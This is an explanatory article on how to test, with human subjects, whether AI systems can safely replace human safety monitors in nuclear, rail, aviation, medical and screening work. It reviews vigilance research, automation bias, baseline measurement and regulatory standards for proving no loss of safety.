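# Testing AI systems with human subjects before they take over human safety monitoring

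## What human safety monitors do and what changes when AI takes over

Human safety monitors watch a process for signs of danger and act or raise the alarm when those signs appear. They include operators in nuclear power station control rooms, second pilots in airliners, nurses beside sedated patients, and radiologists screening X-rays for cancer. More recently, they also include people who review the actions a software agent proposes and approve or block them. Many safety rules depend on these monitors being present.

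An AI system can now do some of this watching. Before a regulator lets it take over, somebody has to find out whether safety would suffer, and the direct way to do that is a test with human subjects. Investigators put people who do the work through realistic situations, some of them dangerous, and record which dangers they catch with and without the AI system. People belong in the test even when the AI system would do most of the watching, because nearly every such change leaves somebody with a safety duty. "Automation does not mean humans are replaced; quite the opposite," Sheridan and Parasuraman wrote in *Human-Automation Interaction* (2005). The test should therefore cover the whole replacement arrangement, meaning the AI system together with the people, procedures and equipment that would operate after the change. The people who keep safety duties are called the remaining staff.

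### The monitor's work in four steps

A monitor notices something, interprets it, decides what to do, and then acts or calls for help. These steps are a condensed version of a scheme that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2016, after its staff reviewed thousands of papers on how people perform and fail in control rooms and similar workplaces.

When the water level in a tank begins to fall, a control room operator first has to notice the reading. She may miss it because too many other signals compete for her attention or because nothing makes this one stand out. Next she has to work out whether it means a leak, an open valve or a broken sensor. The NRC describes this step as a loop in which the evidence shapes her understanding of the plant and that understanding guides what she looks at next, so an early wrong guess can persist. Then she decides what to do. Written procedures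 settle much of this for nuclear crews, but in some situations they don't cover, she has to rely on her own expertise. Last, she acts, for example by closing a valve, and she can still close the wrong one or forget a step. The NRC counts teamwork as a fifth function, with its own failures of communication and leadership, while the four-step scheme includes it under calling for help. In practice, operators carry out several steps at once and return to earlier ones.

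The later steps matter as much as the first. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University gives the example of people who were able to oversee autonomous vehicles but still could not intervene in time to prevent a crash.

A monitor can miss a dangerous event, or it can raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong. Medical writers call these errors false negatives and false positives, as do Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, a study of software that marks suspicious spots on breast X-rays for a radiologist. They point out that a designer can often greatly reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, up to the point where the false alarms make the tool useless. A claim that a system "catches 95% of events" therefore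 means little without its false-alarm rate.

### Three ways of replacing the monitor

Automation can enter at any of the four steps. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into nearly the same steps: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They argued that designers can automate each step separately, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. This division is useful for describing what an AI system does, but less reliable for predicting how people will behave around it. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another critic that models of this kind may not describe operators in complex real systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what people do there.

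Most proposals use one of three arrangements. In one, the AI system carries out all four steps with no person on duty. An example would be software that permits or blocks a software agent's commands without asking anyone.

In another arrangement, the AI system watches and calls a person, who has been busy with other things and must take over with no prior knowledge of the situation. CoDoC, a research system for medical images, is similar. It learns when to rely on the output of a diagnostic AI tool and when to pass the image to a clinician. AI Singapore's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2024), which reproduces the developers' announcement, reports 25% fewer false alarms on a large set of UK mammograms than commonly used clinical workflows, without missing any true positives. That is promising, but it is the developers' own figure for one scenario, and they describe the settings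 as hypothetical. It also doesn't show how a clinician would perform in a working clinic when the software hands over only the difficult images.

The remaining arrangement keeps fewer people on watch, each covering more ground with the AI system's help, such as one crew for several reactor units or one nurse for several rooms. This also changes the kind of work they do. At the same National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its easy calls. Staff stress and anxiety rose because the easy calls had been their rest, and now every call was hard. A call centre is quite different from a control room, but the same thing could happen wherever software takes the routine cases and leaves people the difficult ones.

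### Why people watch poorly for rare events

Research on keeping watch began with a wartime failure. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from a National Academies study of tank crews, describes how British airborne radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more of the blips that marked German submarines the longer they watched, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. Radar operators of the time worked eight-hour shifts, according to Noyes's short history of the subject. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate the missed blips.

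Mackworth built what he called the Clock Test, which the Oxford psychologist Nir Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Some people did this for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

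Detection fell sharply after the first 30 minutes and stayed low. The break restored it fully. In another version, participants also had to wait for a telephone message, which made them worse overall. After an hour they got the call, which urged them to try harder, and their performance jumped. Telling people that an aircraft on a second display had entered a danger zone, and that they should expect more signals, had no effect, so knowing that the task matters is evidently not enough to keep people attentive.

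According to the National Academies chapter, the first drop is about 10 percent after half an hour, followed by a slower decline over the rest of a two-hour session. Many later experiments have found the same pattern, often with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

The clock test differs from monitoring a reactor or a sedated patient in how often signals appear and how much there is to watch. The pointer skips 12 times in 20 minutes, or once every 100 seconds, while a real monitor may wait weeks for a critical event, meaning an event that somebody must detect or handle to prevent serious harm. This probably makes the problem worse in real monitoring, since the National Academies chapter also finds that people detect signals less accurately the rarer they are. But real displays are also richer than a moving pointer. In experiments where people watched between 6 and 36 sources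 at once for several hours, detection declined little or not at all over time. Those people still missed many signals, but at a steadier rate.

Psychologists have also disagreed since 1963 about what declines. A tired watcher may see less well, or may see as well as before but want more evidence before reporting anything. A third possibility, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University, is that the watcher has stopped looking for a while. A watcher who has become reluctant to report will give fewer false alarms as well as fewer detections, so experimenters who count only misses cannot tell reluctance from dulled perception.

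All this makes a serious case for replacement, because an AI system may well monitor better than people do. The National Academies chapter calls monitoring for infrequent signals a task for which humans "are not well suited". Software does not become less attentive in the second hour of a night shift, though its accuracy can fall for other reasons, such as a change in the data it receives. People also make mistakes under good conditions. Strigini and colleagues note that a reader's chance of missing a cancer on a screening film may be well over 10%.

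When software takes over monitoring from a person, someone often has to monitor the software instead and watch for its rare failures. Better software fails less often, and people are more likely to miss rare signals. David Bates of Harvard University raised the same worry at the National Academies workshop in June 2024, that people will oversee AI less closely as its accuracy improves.

### Automation bias and being out of the loop

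Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to treat the absence of an alert as a sign of safety, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a radiologist might recall a healthy patient because the software marked a harmless shadow, or miss a tumour because the software marked nothing. Some researchers use the term only for the first kind of error. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, argue that wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Having fewer people monitor more things creates that condition. Researchers can measure the effect in a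 particular workplace by planting errors in the software's output.

A person is out of the loop when they have not been following a process and so are slow to understand it and take over. They lack situation awareness, which is accurate knowledge of the current state of the process and where it is heading. In an allAfrica article of August 2026, Cindy Hendrikse, an aviation-law researcher who used to work in air traffic services in Johannesburg, described how this happens to air traffic controllers. As automation moves controllers from separating aircraft to supervising a system, their mental picture of the traffic and their manual skills fade. If the system then fails, their workload, the mental and physical demand of the task, rises sharply when they are least practised at handling it. Her evidence includes a survey of controllers in several countries, which records their own reports and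 does not measure how many conflicts they would miss. It does fit *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which says that a person can safely take over from a failing AI system only if they have enough situation awareness and the means to intervene. Without the means, the paper warns, a firm can end up with people who are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so.

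### Why a score for the AI alone cannot settle the matter

Suppose a person and an AI system watch the same process, each catches 90% of critical events, and an event counts as caught if either raises an alarm. Out of 1,000 critical events, each misses 100. If their errors are independent, the AI system also misses a tenth of the 100 that the person misses, so the pair misses 10 and catches 99%. If the two miss the same 100 events, the pair catches 90%, no more than either alone.

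When the person is removed, the AI system alone detects 90% of events in both cases, the same rate as the person it replaces. In the first case, detection falls from 99% to 90%, and the number of missed events rises from 10 to 100. In the second case, detection does not change.

Strigini and colleagues give the general rule for the chance that both miss:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(person misses) + covariance

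The covariance measures whether the events that are hard for the AI system are also hard for the person. In the example, the product of the two miss rates is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The covariance adds nothing to this if their errors are independent and 0.09 if their errors are identical. It can also be negative, when each is good at what the other finds hard. The pair then catches more than 99% of events, and removing the person lowers that by slightly more than nine percentage points. Strigini and colleagues do not expect a radiologist's errors to be independent of the software's, and they are unsure how feasible it would be to estimate the covariance. It cannot be calculated from two separate accuracy scores, so to learn anything about it, investigators have to give the person and the AI system the same events and see which ones each misses.

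Letting either monitor raise the alarm also increases false alarms. If each monitor gives a false alarm in 5% of uneventful cases, independently of the other, the pair gives one in nearly 10%.

So far we have assumed that the person behaves the same with the AI system as without it. Strigini and colleagues also doubt this assumption, and they built a second model in which the software marks the film first and the radiologist then makes the final decision. In this model, the radiologist's chance of missing a cancer depends on whether the software marked it. Their example uses invented numbers of realistic size, with 90% of the cancers seen in practice being easy to see and 10% difficult. On easy films, the radiologist misses 14% of cancers when the software has marked them and 18% when it has not. On difficult films, the figures are 40% and 90%. A designer can then make the software ten times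 less likely to miss a cancer on either the easy films or the difficult ones. The software's own miss rates in the table are calculated from their numbers by simple weighting.

| Version of the software | Cancers the software misses | Cancers the radiologist misses when using it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Improved on easy films | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Improved on difficult films | 6.7% | 17.1% |

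A hospital that chose by how well the software scored on its own would buy the version improved on easy films, and its radiologists would miss more cancers than with the other version. Radiologists hardly need help on easy films, so better marking there changes little. These figures also assume that radiologists react to the improved software as they did to the old version, but Strigini and colleagues warn that they may become less attentive as they come to rely on it.

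Replacing a person with an AI system can also improve detection where that person now watches alone. If the person catches 90% of events in the first half hour and 80% afterwards, an AI system that catches 90% all night does better, provided that nobody relied on the person for anything else. The result therefore depends as much on how well the present monitors perform, known as the human baseline, as on how well the AI system performs.

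Anyone seeking approval for AI to take over safety monitoring must first list every duty the current monitor performs and measure how well the current staff perform it. They must then agree with the approval body on what would count as a loss of safety. That standard determines how many people and events the test needs, which limits the choice of scenarios, simulators and measures. The remaining staff then need a separate test on cases where the AI system is wrong or silent. The approval body can decide only after these tests. If it approves the change, the operator introduces the system in stages and tests again. Nuclear power, aviation and medicine have each gone through part of this process, and it is now beginning for AI systems that review other AI systems.

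## Listing the monitor's duties and measuring present performance

A job description is a poor guide to what a monitor does, because it tends to leave out the things people do, sometimes against the rules, to make the work safer. In Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, the consultant Dominic Furniss recalls a research project on automating work in intensive care. Nurses sometimes gave an urgent drug without a prescription when no doctor was available. They did not want their managers to know, because they expected the managers to stop the practice rather than plan for it. Software designed from the hospital's written rules might have blocked those nurses when a patient most needed the drug. This is one consultant's recollection, without figures, but it is a good reason to interview monitors in confidence before anyone designs their replacement.

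Investigators therefore need to watch the work and talk to the people who do it, as well as read the rules. Rosenhand, Roth and Multer (2012), in *Cognitive and Collaborative Demands of Freight Conductor Activities*, did this for conductors, the second crew members on American freight trains. They combined field observations with telephone interviews and focus groups of conductors, locomotive engineers (the drivers), trainers and managers. The conductor is formally in charge of the train, but in practice the conductor and engineer watch the track together, plan together and catch each other's mistakes, so closely that the researchers treat them as a single thinking unit. A separate report for the Federal Railroad Administration, the US railway safety regulator, found similar informal cooperation between crews, dispatchers and track workers, and credited it with making the railway safer when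 something unexpected happens.

### What to write down for each duty

For each duty, the list should record the cue that something is wrong, the time available before harm occurs, the action the monitor should take, and the harm if the monitor misses the cue. The investigators then assign the duty to the AI system, the remaining staff, or nobody, and give a reason.

When a job is eliminated, some of its duties may not need to be taken over by anyone. American freight train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to about two by the end of the 1990s, and the Federal Railroad Administration (2022) explains how. The fireman's duty of feeding coal to the engine disappeared with the steam locomotive. The duty of watching the brake pressure passed from people in the caboose at the back to a device on the last car, which still has to work on every trip. In both cases, we can identify the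 duty and what happened to it.

The same exercise is much harder for the conductor. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) made it mandatory for many railroads that want to run trains with one person. The rule sets a default of two crew members. The largest railroads must get approval before using one, as must any railroad that wants to start carrying certain hazardous materials with a one-person crew. Smaller railroads can often just notify the agency.

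A railroad seeking approval for a one-person crew must list every function, duty and task involved in preparing the train, running it, and keeping it safe once it has stopped, and state whether the crew member, another employee or equipment will perform each one. It must then identify every hazard that is new or different compared with a two-person crew, rate how severe and likely each one is, describe how it will address them, and rate them again. The analysis must cover both normal operation and degraded or failed equipment.

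The table below applies the method to some of the conductor's duties. The duties and most of the substitutes come from Rosenhand and colleagues and from the rule. The cues and times are illustrative, and a railroad would have to establish them for its own lines.

| Duty | Cue | Time available | Action | Harm if missed | Who takes it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind the engineer of signals and speed restrictions | Train nears the restriction without slowing | Seconds to minutes | Speak up, then pull the emergency brake | Collision or derailment | Automatic braking system where fitted; elsewhere the engineer alone |
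| Stop the train if the engineer collapses | Engineer slumps or does not answer | Seconds to minutes | Pull the emergency brake | Runaway train | Alerter, a device that brakes if the engineer stops responding |
| Help the engineer stay awake | Long silence, slow replies | Minutes | Talk | Missed signals | Nobody; shorter and more regular shifts may reduce the need |
| Handle the radio while the train moves | Dispatcher calls | Minutes | Take the message down | Distracted engineer | Engineer, after the dispatcher confirms that the train has stopped (for mandatory orders) |
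| Secure a train left standing | Crew must leave the train | Before they leave | Set the hand brakes | Runaway train | Another employee, who has to travel there |
| Unblock a road crossing | Emergency crew asks for access | Minutes | Help to move or divide the train | Ambulance or fire engine arrives late | Named staff, with a stated response time |

The time column can show that a plausible substitute is a poor one. An alerter monitors the engineer's use of the controls, sounds an alarm after a period without activity, and applies the brakes if nobody responds. For locomotives travelling below 20 miles per hour, the rule's explanatory notes give an interval of 110 to 130 seconds. A train moving at just under 20 miles per hour covers about 0.7 miles in 130 seconds, while a conductor in the next seat might notice a collapse at once. The alerter may still be good enough on an empty line, but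 the argument for it has to account for that distance.

The duty in the first row needs to be split across several rows, because what takes it over varies from one stretch of track to the next. Positive train control, the automatic braking system in the table, covered only about 42% of the US network when the agency issued the rule. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)* (2024) reports that even the enhanced versions did not perform every necessary function in every operating environment.

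### A good list with thin measurement behind it

The rule is a useful model for listing the monitor's duties, but a weaker one for measuring present performance. Its appendix offers railroads a grid for rating hazards, in which a hazard that could kill someone is unacceptable if it might occur more than once in a billion operating hours. A railroad running 100 trains around the clock would need more than 1,100 years to accumulate a billion hours, so railroads have to estimate such rates by modelling or judgement. The agency also accepts qualitative ratings, and it does not require railroads to put crews through a trial as part of a petition.

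The petition must contain five years of accident data for the same operation with at least two people on board. The history of the rule shows how little such data can settle. The agency first proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, after a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec in 2013 and the fires killed 47 people. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying its accident data did not establish that one-person operations were less safe. An appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021. The agency then adopted the 2024 rule while conceding that it lacked the data to put a money value on the benefits.

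Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, arguing in part that the agency should have gathered more data first. On 11 August 2026, the Eleventh Circuit rejected all their petitions in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), leaving the rule in force. Reuters, in *Les compagnies ferroviaires américaines de fret voient leur recours rejeté*, reported that one judge dissented, finding that the agency's studies and other evidence did not justify a minimum crew. On 25 September, Curley (2026) reported in *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule* that industry groups had asked the full court to rehear the case.

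Both sides relied on accident records that could hardly have answered the question. Railroads that already used one-person crews had chosen favourable conditions. Indiana Rail Road, the best-known American example, kept its lone operators on duty for 9 to 10 hours instead of the permitted 12, gave most of them fixed five-day schedules and ran mostly trains carrying a single commodity. A good safety record there is weak evidence that one person could safely run a three-mile train of mixed freight at night. Accident records also omit the accidents a conductor prevents by reminding the engineer of a speed restriction in time, so the duty that matters most hardly appears in the data.

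### A simulated locomotive crew

A model can help show which arrangements are worth testing with people. In *Predicting Locomotive Crew Performance in Rail Operations with Human and Automation Assistance*, Nneji, Cummings and Stimpson modeled a five-hour freight trip. They rode along on two trips of two and a half hours at a Canadian railroad that uses one-person crews, logging the start and finish times of about 50 tasks an hour. They added estimates from interviews with railway staff and other specialists. The model generates tasks at random at realistic rates and queues them for the engineer, who handles them one at a time.

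The main output is utilisation, the percentage of time the engineer spends on tasks. Earlier experiments had linked poor performance to utilisation below 30%, when people get bored, and above 70%, when they are overloaded. The researchers turned this into a penalty for each ten-minute interval:

- below 30%: penalty = 1 − 3.33 × utilisation
- from 30% to 70%: no penalty
- above 70%: penalty = 3.33 × utilisation − 2.33

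An engineer who is busy 15% of the time and one who is busy 85% of the time both get a penalty of about 0.5. The researchers simulated 1,000 trips for each arrangement in typical traffic and in heavy traffic, where tasks arrived 3.5 times as often. The automation consisted of positive train control and a kind of cruise control. The figures are mean penalties, so lower is better.

| Help for the engineer | Heavy traffic, penalty for overload | Typical traffic, penalty for too little work |
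|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 10.25 |
| Conductor | 3.21 | 10.96 |
| Automation | 2.71 | 11.06 |
| Conductor and automation | 2.69 | 11.09 |

In heavy traffic, automation relieved the engineer more than a conductor did, and adding a conductor to the automation made no significant difference. In typical traffic, every kind of help made things slightly worse because it took work away from an engineer who already had too little to do.

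This table doesn't show that the conductor can be removed, because nobody in the model makes mistakes. The simulated conductor takes over tasks when the engineer is busy but never notices that the engineer has overlooked a signal, so the model leaves out the duty in the first row of the earlier table. It also leaves out any new work that comes from coordinating with the automation, and the researchers say that its predictions need checking against real outcomes before anyone relies on them. The results can still help in choosing test conditions. If the engineer's quiet hours get quieter after the change, the test has to include them.

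### Three ways to measure the human baseline

Incident records are the obvious place to start measuring the human baseline for each duty, because they describe real work and real harm. But they are sparse, so they are better for finding out which events belong in a test, and how the dangerous ones began, than for measuring how often people miss them. In 2022, American railroads had 1.34 accidents caused by human factors per million train miles. At that rate, a line with half a million train miles a year would average about three such accidents in five years. If a change of crew raised the true rate by half, the average would rise to about five, but even at the old rate, chance alone would produce five or more about one time in four.

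Simulator runs let investigators stage events that they could never allow on a real line. To measure the conductor's reminders, an instructor could play the engineer and let the train approach a speed restriction without slowing. The investigators would record whether the conductor speaks, how soon, and whether she pulls the emergency brake if he ignores her. They should score the crew as well as the individual, because the change would break up the crew. However, people in a simulator know that something is going to happen, and simulated work may be busier than real work. When Nneji and colleagues showed their results to specialists, people who worked in freight found the workload familiar, while some researchers who were used to cab simulators were surprised at how low it was.

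Seeded events avoid some of this because they reach people during their ordinary work. The best-developed example is threat image projection in airport security. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to respond as if it were real. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005) describes the feedback she receives. A message tells her that the image was artificial and whether she caught it. If she raises an alarm when the software has inserted nothing, she gets a different message, and staff can examine the bag. The system therefore records both misses and false alarms from people who are tired, hurried or bored in the usual way.

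Hofer and Schwaninger also found that a single screener sees too few inserted images in a short period for a reliable score, so the results have to accumulate over time or across people. The library of images needs to be large and to resemble the threats that screeners should find, and some images are much harder than others because of the object's angle or the clutter around it. In a comparison of people with an AI system, the inserted images must not come from the library that trained the software, or the software will look better than it is.

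Using the technique in other workplaces takes some care. A false image in a bag harms nobody, because the software can withdraw it before anyone searches the passenger. But a false reading in a live reactor control room could lead an operator to shut down the plant, or to dismiss a real reading as another test. False readings for reactor operators should be planted in a simulator, or in a copy of the data that cannot trigger any action. Airport screening is a convenient model partly because screeners judge separate pictures and give a yes-or-no answer for each.

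### Why rare events need a rare test

Seeding also changes the work it measures, because it makes dangerous events more common. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in a laboratory simulation of baggage screening, and varied only how often a tool was present. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

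Laboratory volunteers are not professionals and have little to lose, so Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe ran a version with radiologists, published in 2013 as *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The difficulty of the cases cannot explain the gap, because the cases were the same, but a test session differs from a working day in more than how common cancer is.

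In a longer series of experiments, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues attributed the extra misses to reluctance to report targets rather than to weaker perception. A baseline measured with too many events therefore has too few misses and probably too many false alarms. They also found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep catching targets when they became rare again. Threat image projection resembles that practice, so the screeners it measures may well perform better than screeners who work without it. If the present monitors do not normally get seeded events, a seeded baseline overstates their usual performance.

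### How the baseline tilts the comparison

Suppose an AI system misses 15% of targets however common they are. That is about twice the miss rate of the volunteers tested with a target in half of the images, and an approval body would probably reject the system. But it is half the miss rate of the same kind of volunteers tested with a target in one image in a hundred. The results differ only because targets are rarer in the second test.

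A baseline that overstates how well human monitors perform can keep out a system that would have saved lives. Applicants have more reason to understate human performance, which can get a system approved that is less safe than the people it replaces. Almost any software looks good compared with people who are new to the job, at the end of a double shift, or working without the colleague and alarms they normally rely on. Scoring the conductor alone also understates human performance when the real safeguard is two people checking each other. An approval body should ask who took part in the test, what shifts they worked, what equipment they had, and how often events occurred, then compare the answers with ordinary work.

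Testing at a realistic threat frequency requires many bags. At one seeded event per 1,000 bags, investigators need 200,000 bags to collect 200 events, compared with 400 bags if half contain a threat. A workable compromise is to measure most events at a higher frequency, run a smaller sample close to the real rate, and use the difference in performance to correct the higher-frequency results. The correction is uncertain because the smaller sample contains few events, and the comparison with the AI system should account for that uncertainty.

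The investigators should also finalize the baseline before anyone sees how the AI system performs. The non-inferiority margin is the largest drop below that baseline that would still count as no meaningful loss, so an applicant who can revise the baseline afterwards can change the pass mark without changing the margin.

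## What approval bodies mean by no loss of safety

Laws and official guidance seldom state a non-inferiority margin. They set standards such as "comparable" or "equivalent" safety, "reasonable assurance", or risk no higher than before. An applicant has to turn such a phrase into numbers before anyone can design a test. Whether the test needs a human baseline also depends on the wording, since only some standards compare the new arrangement with the old one.

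### Comparing the new arrangement with the old one

American nuclear plants must keep a minimum number of licensed operators on shift, under a rule that the NRC issued in 1983 after the accident at Three Mile Island. A plant that wants fewer can ask for an exemption. Under the NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests*, published in 2005, reviewers check that public health and safety will stay "at a level that is comparable" to compliance with the current rules. Before deciding, they must also apply a stricter test, which is whether the exemption would give "at least the same level of assurance" as those rules. A crew that performs slightly worse might count as comparable, but it would fail the stricter test. Both tests compare the exemption with a plant that obeys the staffing rule, and neither requires anyone to have measured how well that plant's crew performs.

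The applicant must show that the proposed crew can do its tasks in the conditions that would strain it most. The guidance calls for performance-based tests, but the data can come from operating experience, simulations with real operators, computer models of human performance, or a mix. An applicant without an available simulator or enough trained operators could therefore rely mostly on models, which the NRC describes as open to challenge because they often rest on little concrete data. The agency's informal *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* add that the formally submitted material must be enough to support the decision. Reviewers may look at other files for confirmation but cannot rely on those alone.

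The 2005 guidance also gives examples of pass marks: tasks may take no more than 10% longer than their nominal time, operators must begin a particular task within 60 seconds of a particular event, and they must omit no actions. The 10% allowance is effectively a margin, although the guidance doesn't call it one. A crew can meet the rule against omitted actions by luck if the test is short, even though that rule sounds stricter.

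American rail signalling has a firmer standard. For new signalling and train control products, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum performance standard* requires a safety analysis showing "with a high degree of confidence" that the product will not create "risk that exceeds the previous condition". As with the train crew-size rule, the railroad does the analysis and a senior official of the Federal Railroad Administration judges it independently. In a full assessment, risk means the cost of preventable accidents, including deaths and injuries, per train mile. An appendix to the same regulations requires the railroad to measure the old and new conditions the same way, counting operating errors in both. The railroad must also check that its conclusion holds under different assumptions about human error rates, which it can estimate without testing anybody.

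Taken literally, "exceeds" allows no margin for a loss of safety. A test with a limited number of people can show only that the difference between two risks is probably smaller than some amount, not that the risks are equal. Under the rail wording, a new system therefore has to perform somewhat better than the old one before a railroad can be highly confident that it is no worse. "Comparable" lets the applicant and the regulator agree on a small loss.

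In aviation, the reference is usually a design requirement. Section 21.21 of the US aviation regulations lets a manufacturer depart from a requirement if other features "provide an equivalent level of safety". The manufacturer must show this, often with test pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether it has.

Some of those requirements contain hidden assumptions about people. Sherry and Bashatah describe one in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*. Official guidance makes test pilots wait before responding to certain malfunctions, allowing one second to detect the problem and three to react. The three-second figure dates from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A test pilot also knows which malfunction is coming, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects none. A manufacturer could therefore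 show that a cockpit with one pilot in cruise is "equivalent" by using a reaction time that nobody has measured in such a cockpit.

### Standards without a human baseline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for "reasonable assurance" that a medical device is safe and effective. Its regulations define a device as safe if its probable health benefits "outweigh any probable risks" when people use it as intended. The manufacturer must supply valid scientific evidence, which normally includes clinical studies for the highest-risk devices. Many other devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale, often without a new clinical study. This wording does not require a comparison with a nurse or radiologist whom the device might replace. Monitoring software could pass because it resembles earlier software, even if hospitals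 used the earlier version alongside a nurse and plan to use the new one without a nurse.

The NRC has recently dropped the comparison for some reactors too. Its *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) covers plants that apply under new licensing rules known as Part 53. Applicants propose their own minimum crew, and reviewers ask whether there is "reasonable assurance that plant safety functions can be maintained". The agency explains that the old crew sizes suit large water-cooled reactors and could require too many or too few operators at other reactors. Reviewers still examine how the applicant validated its staffing plan, so tests with operators remain part of the expected evidence.

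This makes sense for a new design, which has no current crew to compare against. The NRC also expects such plants to need very few or no operator actions that matter greatly in an accident. The standard can't establish whether a crew of that size is as safe as the crews at existing plants. It does not apply to those plants, where that comparison is still possible.

### Comparing the machine with a good driver

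Section 2 of the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would otherwise be.

*Automated vehicles* (2026), a draft the government published for consultation in June, proposes to ask for equal safety, not higher. It would judge a vehicle's behaviour by how well it controls its movements, anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules, deals with other road users and adapts to conditions. The government reasons that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will together be as safe as those drivers. That inference is plausible for people, because someone who handles one junction well can usually handle the next. But software may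 pass a long list of situations and then fail in one that a learner driver would find easy.

The draft also leaves out how a vehicle hands control back to the person inside, which the government plans to cover in other rules. A vehicle could therefore drive well, hand over badly and still satisfy the principles. For anyone replacing a human monitor, the handover is the part that most needs testing with human subjects.

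"Careful and competent" is hard to measure, and participants in government workshops often found it ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more usable definition, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Investigators could recruit such drivers, test them and the automated system on the same events, and compare the results.

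The table sets the standards side by side.

| Standard | What the new arrangement is compared with | Who must prove it | Tests with human subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear staffing: "comparable" | A plant that follows the staffing rule | Plant seeking the exemption | Expected, but past experience or models may replace them |
| US reactors under Part 53: "reasonable assurance" | Nothing earlier; the crew must keep the plant's safety functions working | Applicant | Expected, with the same alternatives |
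| US rail signalling: no risk above "the previous condition" | The line before the change, sometimes adjusted | Railroad | Optional; the analysis must count human error |
| US aircraft design: "equivalent level of safety" | The design requirement that the aircraft does not meet | Manufacturer | Common with test pilots; a comparison with airline crews is optional |
| US medical devices: "reasonable assurance" | Benefits against risks, or a similar device already on sale | Manufacturer | Normal for the highest-risk devices; often optional for others |
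| UK self-driving vehicles: "careful and competent" | A good human driver | Company seeking authorisation | Not specified in the draft, which judges the vehicle's behaviour |

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act covers many kinds of work, and it does not require an AI system to monitor safety as well as the person it replaces. Its requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components in electricity supply. Four of its articles are most relevant here.

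Article 9 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. Before sale, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set in advance, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. These thresholds resemble a non-inferiority margin, which is also fixed before the test, but the provider chooses them and need not relate them to human performance. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider also assesses its own compliance, with no outside approval body.

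Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority".

Article 60 lets a provider try a system in real-world conditions before selling it, normally for up to six months. The provider needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent, and it must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. Such a trial could test human oversight well, but it is optional, and its conditions mainly protect the participants. They don't specify how many of the system's errors the overseers should catch.

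These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly beforehand (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Critics say that the Act requires a human overseer without requiring proof that oversight works. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) writes of the duty to provide a competent, trained person with authority, "Nobody says how exactly to do that or enforce it." This goes a little far, because Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do. She also cites a report that several contractors who graded the answers of OpenAI's models lost their work for using AI to do the grading. They were helping to train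 a model rather than overseeing a high-risk system under the Act, but the case shows that people appointed to review AI output may not do the review themselves.

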